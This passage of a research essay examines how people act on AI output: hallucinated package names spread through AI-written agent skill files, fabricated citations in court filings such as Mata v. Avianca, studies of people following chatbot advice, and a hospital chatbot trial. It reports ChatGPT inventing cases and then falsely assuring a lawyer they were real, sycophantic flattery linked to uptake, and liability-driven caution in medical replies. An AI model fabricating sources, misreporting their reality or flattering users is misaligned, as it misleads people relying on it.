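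It is also hard to say how many of the real users had relied on AI. Some might have known the tool's name and guessed that the package had the same one. Others could have copied the command from a person. Lanyado found it in the installation instructions for a research project by the Chinese company Alibaba. A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the project as GraphTranslator. Whoever wrote those instructions may have got the command from a model, but anyone who followed them was trusting Alibaba. The experiment still shows that an attacker could have reached a great many machines through this name.

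The name react-codeshift is a clearer case of invention. It combines the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, describes finding the name in 237 code repositories on GitHub, although nobody had ever published a package with that name. Eriksen registered it in January 2026.

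Eriksen traced the mistake in all 237 repositories to one upload from October 2025, which contained 47 AI-written "skills", files of instructions for software agents. About a hundred of the repositories were copies that kept the file in its original place. One user put it into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. Apparently none of the people who copied the file checked whether the package existed.

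The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. According to Eriksen, a new npm package that nobody is looking for gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that. The first 74 downloads are therefore normal for an unwanted package, and only the 12 later ones suggest that anything was trying to use it.

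Those 12 probably came from software agents, because the name appeared in files written for agents to load and follow, which people have little reason to open. The download statistics do not show who or what requested the file, though Eriksen treats the downloads as proof that agents were running the command. The installer asks for confirmation before it fetches a new package, and either an agent or a person could have answered yes. If an agent did, nobody formed a belief about react-codeshift or decided to install it, and the last thing a person did was copy the skill file, perhaps months earlier.

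### What reduces the harm

Looking a package up before installing it doesn't protect users if an attacker has registered the name, because the package exists and passes the check. The check does catch names that nobody has registered, but installing one of those would only produce an error.

Raj and Sahu (*Names Can Hurt*, 2026) therefore built a checker that also examines a package's registry entry, relying mostly on how many maintainers the package has and whether the entry links to GitHub. When they tested it on code from open models, it raised 179 flags, often for the same name more than once. About half of the flags were for names already on PyPI, which checking only whether a name exists would have missed. Not all of these packages were dangerous; one was taskgraph, which belongs to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox.

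Their full system prompts the model again if the checker flags a name, and switches to a larger model if that fails. For 76% of 300 requests, it produced code in which the checker flagged no names, though some of that code may include bad packages that the checker missed. More than a third of the requests were deliberate attempts to make the model invent packages, and the system did much better on routine tasks.

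Other defences try to stop the model from inventing package names. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested seven of them on eight small open models and four programming languages. The most effective on average was giving the model relevant entries from the package registry along with the request, which lowered the share of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%. It helped in Python, Ruby and Rust but raised the rate in JavaScript by an average of 12.7 percentage points.

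Five of the defences changed decoding, the step that chooses each next piece of text using the model's calculated probabilities. Always choosing the most probable piece lowered the average rate to 25.6%, but a more elaborate method called DoLa raised it to 38.0%. A low rate can be misleading, because a model can avoid inventing packages by recommending hardly any. These models invented names far more often than the ones Churilov tested, so the results may not apply to large commercial models. Djire and colleagues also put made-up package names into some requests, which raised the rate by up to 45 percentage points. A user who repeats a false name from elsewhere may therefore get more invented names instead of a correction.

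Users can explicitly ask for secure code. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave five newer models 1,126 of the real user requests in their study and tried several additions to the wording. Telling the model to act as a security researcher didn't reliably help. Including the scanner's report on the original code lowered the average severity of the remaining flaws for most models. This doesn't show that the programs had fewer flaws, because average severity can fall while the number of flaws stays the same. Mousavi and colleagues found that requests about specific security problems fixed some mistakes but not all. These methods also require the user or the tool's designer to think about security beforehand.

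The evidence that human review helps is indirect. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested. Participants who solved the folder task securely tended either to know about the problem already or to come across it while searching the web. This suggests that reviewers need to know what to look for, and users who copy code because they can't write it may not know.

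Registries can protect people who don't check what they install. When npm removes a malicious package, it can put an empty placeholder under the same name so that nobody else can take it. Churilov found 23 names with a history of malware, 13 of which already had placeholders. Someone who copies a command with one of those 13 names gets a package that does nothing, and may not know why the program doesn't work.

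## Court filings that cite cases a model made up

Unlike programmers installing a package, lawyers have a formal duty to check what they file. Anyone who files a document in a United States federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have some basis in law. The filing then goes on a public record, and the opposing side has good reason to look for mistakes in it. Court cases therefore offer unusually detailed evidence of how someone can act on a fabrication they were responsible for catching.

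The made-up part is usually a citation. Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions and say where each one can be found. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court in January 2023 to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel used Schwartz's testimony and ChatGPT history to reconstruct what the lawyer did next.

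Schwartz had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT, then about three months old, from the press and his family, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine". An ordinary search engine may return useless cases, but it doesn't make them up, so someone who thought of ChatGPT this way had little reason to wonder whether the cases were real.

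Schwartz's first message told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused), rather than asking whether it was. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed, then agreed with the argument without citing any cases. When he asked for supporting case law, then for specific rulings, then for more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

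He checked the firm's database and found two of the cases, which may have reassured him. He searched for the full text of another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but could not find it. He told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up."

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that they were all real and could be found in the main legal databases. In his first affidavit, he suggested that he had asked before one of the filings and that the answer had misled him. He later said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the cases were fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel found that these contradictory accounts damaged his credibility. Schwartz may therefore not have checked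 with ChatGPT before filing, as the story is often told. Even if he did, the answer was a poor check because it came from the same model that made up the cases.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than twenty-five years. By signing, LoDuca vouched for ChatGPT's output, though nothing suggests he knew ChatGPT was involved.

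Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the document. In April the judge ordered them to produce copies, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The text of *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death, turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Schwartz did not admit until 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT.

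In June 2023 Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, and that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had come clean in March or April. ChatGPT's output explains the first filing fairly well, but it explains much less of what the lawyers did in April, when they had read or could have read a plain warning that the cases did not exist.

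### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had collected 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction from court documents.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts court and tribunal decisions in which the judge found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, a choice Charlotin describes as a judgment call. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer corrected before a judge wrote about them. It covers the United States best because court records are easier to get there. Some of the listed decisions contain only a warning and no punishment.

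Most entries concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) lawyers. Worldwide, more than 800 entries involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a separate British collection, provisionally attributes 64% of its entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

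Lee warns that these shares are not error rates. Lawyers might account for fewer entries because they make fewer mistakes, file fewer AI-assisted documents, or are better at spotting a problem before the judge does.

The model responsible is usually unknown. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About half of those mention ChatGPT, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Some people may not have meant to consult an AI. Schwartz had mistaken a chatbot for a search engine. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search.

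### Fabrications in court orders

A false citation in a filing has no legal force, because a filing is only a request to the judge. It becomes more serious if the judge repeats it in an order.

In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued a decision in a lawsuit by investors against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about errors in it. According to Grassley (2025), the senator who looked into the matter, the lawyers wrote that the decision attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted words that did not appear in the court decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of some earlier cases. Neals withdrew the decision and wrote in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone.

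Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, withdrew an order the same year after the parties found errors in it. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Printing the cases is a crude check, but it can expose a made-up case because staff would have no text to print unless that was made up too.

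Made-up cases can also reach a court order through the lawyers. Judges in some American courts let one side draft the order it hopes to get, and a judge who agrees with the result can sign the draft, whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman had asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, saying that her husband had not looked for her properly before the case went ahead without her. The judge refused in an order that relied on two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases earlier, appeared to have written the order. On appeal, 11 of that lawyer's 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. It did not determine who had put the cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the lawyer's brief.

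The use of AI is clearer in *Payne v. State* (2026), in which a woman serving a life sentence for murder asked for a new trial. A prosecutor wrote most of the order denying her request, and the order cited cases that do not exist. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that the prosecutor apologised for not verifying AI-generated citations. The Supreme Court of Georgia suspended the prosecutor from practising before it and told the trial judge to issue a new order without the fake cases.

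None of this shows that the fabrications changed a result. A judge who signs a draft may already have decided to rule that way, and might have signed a version with real citations. But the woman in *Shahid* had to appeal to get a hearing that didn't rely on invented law, and she might have lost if her side had not looked up the two cases.

### Penalties as a deterrent

When the Mata story broke in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would stop many lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called this expectation naive. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and the count for 2026 had reached 361 by mid-October.

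Penalties did not end the practice, but they may have reduced it. Measuring the effect would require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, and nobody counts AI-assisted filings. Their number has probably grown a great deal. Nearly 70% of the lawyers in a survey reported by Bloomberg Law (2025) used AI for legal research. If lawyers had filed twenty times as many AI-assisted documents in 2025 as in 2024, a fifteenfold rise in recorded cases would mean that the rate of fabrication had fallen. If they had filed only three times as many, the rate would have risen fivefold, unless judges and opponents had also become better at catching fabrications. Charlotin also had to find decisions from before April 2025 retrospectively, which complicates the comparison.

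The number of cases seems to have started falling in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the list's 2,334 cases for earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the list at only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025. So more than 200 of the older decisions appear to have been added after 2025 ended, and the counts for the latest quarters could grow in the same way.

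Charlotin thinks the decline is real and mostly due to better models and tools. If that is right, the decline is weak evidence that penalties work. Lawyers may also be making mistakes that are harder to catch. Hicks points out that AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, and checking that the case exists won't reveal the error.

Penalties may have only a modest effect. Someone who believes, as Schwartz did, that the tool can't invent cases sees no risk, so the publicity probably matters more than the fine. Most fines are also small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a monetary penalty of more than $1 in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. It found a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 of the 587.

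Courts also tend to be lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 cases and found that delay, concealment and blaming others often made the consequences worse. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming answer would probably have meant a lighter sanction. This leniency gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes quickly, which limits the harm, but it does less to make them check before filing.

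Even a direct warning may not stop a lawyer from citing invented cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case, promised not to do it again, and then repeated the mistake.

People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, but the federal duty of reasonable inquiry also applies to them, and the penalties for a mistake can be heavy. Eight days before the Mata order, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented plaintiff who had cited two invented cases, and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's legal costs. But many self-represented people go to court only once, and they are less likely than lawyers to have heard about the penalties others received.

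## How often people follow a chatbot's personal and financial advice

Someone who goes to bed earlier or asks for a pay rise because a chatbot suggested it usually leaves no record, unlike a lawyer who cites an invented case in a public court filing. Researchers therefore have to ask people later what they did, as a British trial did, or watch them make a decision in a study, as a South Korean pension experiment did. Most people in both studies took some of the advice, but neither study shows directly how many acted in the real world because of it.

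### The British trial

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or were overdue for promotion. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to talk for 20 minutes with one of nine versions of a chatbot. All nine ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the most widely used at the time.

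In eight of the nine versions, the model discussed the participant's problem. These versions differed in three ways. The researchers gave the model either a short safety instruction or a long one that required evidence-based advice and referral to experts where needed. They asked it for either any advice that could help or specific steps the user could take. They either gave it personal information, such as demographic details and questionnaire scores, or withheld it. The ninth version was the control, a chat about a hobby or interest.

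About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. At that point, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues also call this gap of about 16 percentage points a 27% increase, because 75.6 is 27% more than 59.5.

The share of people who did something because of the chatbot's advice probably lies somewhere between 16% and 75.6%. The range is wide because the trial can't separate two explanations for why so many people in the hobby group said yes. If they mostly wanted to please the researchers, misremembered, or had planned to do the thing anyway, a similar share of the advice groups probably said yes for the same reasons, and only the extra 16 points reflect the advice. But GPT-4o also gave the hobby group about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange without being told to, and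 trying a new recipe is easier than confronting a manager. If many of them followed these suggestions, 16 points is too low.

The question was also yes-or-no, so a person who took one suggestion out of ten counts the same as one who took all ten. The problem-focused conversations contained more advice than the hobby chats, and participants who received more advice were more likely to report following it. Part of the 16 points may therefore come from having more suggestions to choose from.

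### Which advice people said they followed

Personal information slightly raised the share of people who reported following the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. The safety instructions and the request for specific steps made no detectable difference.

People who discussed health were more likely to report following advice (73.0%) than people who discussed careers (64.8%), with relationships in between (70.5%). Two or three weeks may be too short to act on much career advice. All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so they probably come from a different count of participants, and the order of the topics is more informative than the percentages themselves.

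Luettgau and colleagues also compared how often participants followed advice on problems of different severity, as rated by the participants and by a language model. Participants were most likely to say they had followed the advice when the problem was of intermediate severity. They were least likely to say so for problems they themselves rated most severe, though 62% still did.

Advice on a severe problem can be modest. For example, a chatbot may suggest that someone with serious depression see a doctor or go for a short walk. The researchers therefore measured the stakes of the advice separately. A language model picked out the main suggestion in each conversation and rated how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the severity of the problem.

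The stakes made no detectable difference to whether people followed advice, and more than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that users do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences is stronger than the data support. The estimated effect was a slight drop in following as the stakes rose, and its margin of error only just included zero. The researchers also say that most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the trial is a weak test of what people do when a lot depends on the advice.

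Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. They were also more likely to follow advice if the chatbot flattered them more or seemed to be seeking their approval, although an overall score for sycophancy showed no link. The researchers tested five components of sycophancy separately only after finding no link with the overall score, so one or two could have stood out by chance. These findings are also only correlations. A person who arrives determined to start running may write enthusiastic messages, draw more praise, and go running whatever the chatbot replies. The same caution applies to the finding that younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users reported following advice more often.

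### Well-being afterwards

The trial found that discussing a problem had no lasting benefit over discussing a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, work and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared.

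People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. This was just as true in the hobby group, so the content of the personal advice probably wasn't the reason. People who were already motivated to make a change may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. Personal information again made a small difference. Participants whose chatbot had it were doing slightly better at follow-up than the other advice groups, but no better than the hobby group.

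Averages can hide a minority who were harmed, so the researchers also counted people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. This happened to roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group, including the control group.

### How far the claim holds

The paper's title states that people "readily follow" personal advice from AI. This fairly describes what participants reported about everyday advice, but it is less certain that it describes what they did.

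Self-reports can be wrong in either direction. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people how they used chatbots and compared the answers with their chat histories, which contained about 140,000 messages. The participants under-reported how often they asked a chatbot to judge or decide a personal matter for them. This error concerns asking for advice rather than following it, but it shows that people don't always exaggerate AI's influence on their lives. Chat histories would not have settled whether participants in the British trial followed the advice either, because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, they often don't show whether the user took it. Measuring what people think of an adviser doesn't show whether they follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants trusted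 AI advisers more than human ones but donated no differently.

The trial also provides very little evidence about harmful advice, because a second model screened the chatbot's messages. A later manual review found that only 0.09% of the messages were potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. These figures depend on a judgement that experts find difficult. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors showed only slight to fair agreement when they rated example answers to train the screening model.

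Other features of the trial could have made participants less likely than ordinary users to follow the advice. The researchers told them to treat it with caution. They were also there for a paid study, whereas someone who turns to a chatbot after a quarrel wants an answer and may be readier to use it. The trial did not recruit people in crisis, and it covered one 20-minute conversation, in one country, with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o since replaced by newer models. A rate of around 75% is therefore a poor guide to how a distressed person would respond after weeks of conversation with a current model.

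### The pension experiment

Choi and colleagues recorded people's choices before and after the advice, so they did not need to ask whether people had followed it. The participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 with workplace pensions in which the employee chooses the investments and bears the risk. In the study, they chose investments for a hypothetical pension from eleven products, ranging from one that guaranteed the original sum to some with very high risk. They could earn a real bonus of up to 30,000 won (about 20 US dollars), depending on how their final portfolio grew in a computer simulation.

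Two OpenAI models made the recommendations from the same table of products. GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the money into high-risk products, and GPT-4o put in 20%. The researchers asked each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4o gave only 16 times, so an employee who asked the same question twice could easily have received two different portfolios.

Chance decided which recommendation each participant saw. If nobody had paid any attention to the advice, the two groups should have ended up with about the same share in high-risk products. If everyone had copied it, the shares would have differed by 40 percentage points. After an adjustment for where people started, they differed by 13.7 points:

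share of the advice that reached the decision = difference in final choices / difference in advice = 13.7 / 40 = 0.34

Choi and colleagues made the same calculation for the whole portfolio. They scored each portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups' final averages differed by 0.368, which is the overall figure of about 37% (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%).

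This comparison cancels out changes that people would have made anyway, but it also removes the effect of anything the two recommendations had in common. For example, neither recommendation included Product 9, which had lost money over most of the periods shown. If the advice had persuaded everyone to drop Product 9, the groups would still have looked the same on that product.

#### One participant's weight of advice

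The researchers also calculated how far each individual moved, using a version of the weight of advice. Suppose a participant starts with all the money in Product 1, the guaranteed one, and sees the aggressive recommendation, which puts 10% there. The participant cuts Product 1 to 55% and puts the other 45% into Product 11, one of the riskiest. For Product 1 alone,

weight of advice = (55 − 100) / (10 − 100) = 0.5

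For Product 11, where the recommendation was 30%, the same formula gives (45 − 0) / (30 − 0) = 1.5, because the participant overshot. To get one figure for the whole portfolio, Choi and colleagues multiply the actual change in each product by the recommended change, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared recommended changes. In this example,

weight of advice = (−45 × −90 + 45 × 30) / 9,850 = 5,400 / 9,850 ≈ 0.55

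This participant went a little over halfway towards the recommendation, while also making a bet on Product 11 that the AI had not suggested.

Among the real participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among people who changed their portfolio, or 0.41 if those who changed nothing count as 0. The 0.41 includes any moves towards the recommendation that people would have made without it, so the randomised figure of 37% is better evidence of the AI's influence.

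About 77% of all participants moved at least somewhat towards the advice, close to the 75.6% in the British trial who said they had followed theirs. The tasks were too different for this similarity to mean much, but it shows how a high rate of reported following can go with a moderate effect, because someone who moved halfway could truthfully say they had followed the advice.

#### What the advice changed

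The aggressive recommendation raised the expected return of people's portfolios by about 1.2 percentage points a year, with a corresponding increase in risk. It had no detectable effect on expected return per unit of risk. A saver's choice of model could therefore affect how much risk they take without making them a better investor.

Half of the participants saw a short explanation with the recommendation. In this group, 41% of the advice carried through to their decisions, compared with 32% for those who saw only the numbers, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The quality of an explanation may matter more than its presence. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

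Some people may have held back because they overrated their own choices. After the task, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were wrong changed their portfolios about as much as other people did, but they moved only 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the rest. However, they may have formed this belief afterwards to justify their decision.

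The experiment recorded participants' decisions but did not change their actual pensions. Typing new numbers into a table takes a minute, while moving real savings means finding the right form and risking far more than a 20-dollar bonus. Evidence on real money is weaker and again relies on people's own accounts. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a survey by the personal finance company NerdWallet in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI said it had hurt their finances. The survey had no control group, so some of them might have lost money without the advice. One in five of those who followed such advice had acted immediately, without asking a follow-up question.

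### How much personalisation adds

Personalisation means giving the model information about the user so that it can tailor its answer. The increase in the British trial was about four points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to eight points. Every version of the chatbot received the participant's answer to a question about the topic, so the increase reflects the effect of extra detail beyond knowing the user's problem. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in ordinary use, where a chatbot may remember dozens of earlier conversations.

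A longer trial gives little support to that suggestion. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither. After the first session, both personalised groups reported taking up less of the advice than the third group. Uptake then rose in every group, and it rose fastest in the questionnaire group, which had made up about half of the gap by the fifth day.

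The chatbot with a memory had no stored information about users in the first session, but it already had the same instructions for personalising its answers. Those instructions, rather than any stored information, probably explain the low uptake that day. People also answered right after each conversation, before they could do much about the advice, so their answers reflect intentions more than actions.

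Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether personalisation made people less critical. After the last session, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered some that were impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of these than the other groups did. There was some sign that people whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

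Rahman and colleagues found a much larger effect when a chatbot used personal facts to argue for something. They had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers gave the model a ranking to present as its own judgement. For half of the participants, the model was also told to tie every reply to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, age or income. In that half, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The tailored arguments also moved people closer to the model's ranking. Matching the chatbot's tone to the user's personality had no reliable effect.

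People who heard tailored arguments felt that the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct or more trustworthy. A company that checked only those ratings would have missed the effect.

There are several likely reasons why the increase was 24 points here but four in the British trial. The researchers had picked stocks that were about equally good, so participants had little reason to defend their first choice, and they could change it within minutes without penalty. Participants in the British trial had to do something in their own lives. More than 70% of them also reported following advice that wasn't personalised, which left less room for an increase. The most important difference is probably that GPT-5.4 used personal information to push a particular answer. On this evidence, personal information adds a few points at most to how often people follow ordinary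 advice, and may add considerably more when a system uses it to persuade.

ChatGPT has had access to this kind of information since June 2026, when OpenAI began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". Rahman and colleagues note that in OpenAI's example, ChatGPT tailors advice on saving to the user's location and salary. GPT-5.4 used both, among other facts, in the stock experiment, though ChatGPT is presumably not instructed to argue for an option chosen in advance.

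## Patients who ask a chatbot before they see a doctor

The British trial relied on people's own reports, and the South Korean experiment used a fictional pension. Hospitals, however, record what doctors prescribe and which tests they order, so researchers can check whether talking to a chatbot changed a patient's care. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which one in four American adults used AI for health advice. About six in ten of them used it to read up on a condition before seeing a doctor.

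Patients cannot write their own prescriptions, so a chatbot's advice can change what they are prescribed only if they raise it with their doctor and the doctor responds to it.

### An experiment at a hospital in Sichuan

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment that ran at a large public hospital in south-west China from 2 June to 3 July 2025. Patients there book directly with specialists, without a family doctor to advise them first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. Nearly half of the patients were farmers, and the researchers expected few of them to be using AI already. A start-up had built the chatbot by adapting a general-purpose language model for health questions. Patients with access received a link as soon as they booked online, typically about a day before the appointment.

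The researchers randomised twice. They first divided the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors into 117 whose patients might get the link and 62 whose patients never would. Then, for each online booking with one of the 117, chance decided whether the patient got the link. This produced three groups of completed visits:

- 5,828 visits by patients who got the link (the link group)
- 5,838 visits by patients who saw the same doctors without getting the link (the control group)
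- 6,010 visits to the other 62 doctors (the unexposed group)

The link group and the control group saw the same doctors, so comparing them shows the effect of the link. But if doctors got used to informed patients and began treating everyone differently, the control group would change too, and the comparison would understate the effect. The unexposed group provides a check for this, because its doctors never saw anyone who had the link.

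### What the chatbot told patients

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits in the link group, or 17%. Younger people, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. Most conversations had just one message and one reply, and two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them.

The chatbot, rather than the patient, usually brought up treatment. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these mentions by whether the chatbot recommended the treatment or test and whether it added a caution, such as a side effect or a warning against taking something without medical advice.

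| Topic | Recommended without caution | Recommended with caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| General medication | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |

The chatbot attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of general medication and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics. Most of the cautions about general medication came with a recommendation, such as to take paracetamol for a high fever but avoid strong cough medicines. With antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, the chatbot mostly just warned against them, telling one patient that antibiotics would do nothing for a cavity. It gave almost no warnings about tests, although they cost money and can lead to further unnecessary tests.

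### Where the caution came from

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of being sued. A developer might be blamed if a medicine it recommended hurt someone, while the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published rules for its models at the time listed protecting the company from legal harm as one of their aims.

The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, to see whether they gave similar advice. All six recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions. They recommended medicines without caution in 10% to 56% of mentions, depending on the model. The researchers argue that the models would agree more closely if they were simply reflecting medical evidence, so the strength of the caution must be a design choice.

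The spread is partly due to wording. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, which counted as a recommendation without caution even though it left the decision to the doctor. A careful adviser would also show some caution about medicines when talking to someone they cannot examine who is about to see a doctor. The comparison is fairly good evidence that developers' choices affect how cautious a model is, but weaker evidence that liability is the reason.

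### What changed at the appointments

Care changed in the same direction as the advice. The link lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points and antibiotic prescriptions by 1.5. The share of visits that included a test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%.

These figures are averages over everyone who got the link, including the 83% of visits before which nobody used it. Comparing users with non-users would not give the effect of using the chatbot, because users were younger and more often employed, and such patients may get fewer prescriptions anyway. The researchers instead kept the random comparison and scaled it up. A fall of 4.6 points across 5,828 visits means that about 268 fewer visits ended in a prescription. If a link that nobody opened had no effect, all 268 must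 come from the 998 visits before which the patient used the chatbot:

effect of using the chatbot = effect of getting the link / share who used it

For prescriptions this is −4.6 / 0.171, or about −27 percentage points, and for tests it is 2.7 / 0.171, or about 16 points. Economists call −4.6 and 2.7 intention-to-treat effects, and −27 and 16 treatment-on-the-treated effects. The treatment-on-the-treated effects apply to the kind of patient who opens such a link, and people who ignored it might have responded less.

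A fall of 27 points is a large effect for what was usually a single reply, and another result suggests that the scaled-up figures may be too high. For traditional Chinese medicine, the same division gives a fall of about 13 points among users. But the chatbot mentioned traditional Chinese medicine in only 11% of its replies, and so in at most about 14% of conversations. If those mentions explained the whole fall, nearly every patient who saw one would have had to go without a traditional remedy that the doctor would otherwise have prescribed.

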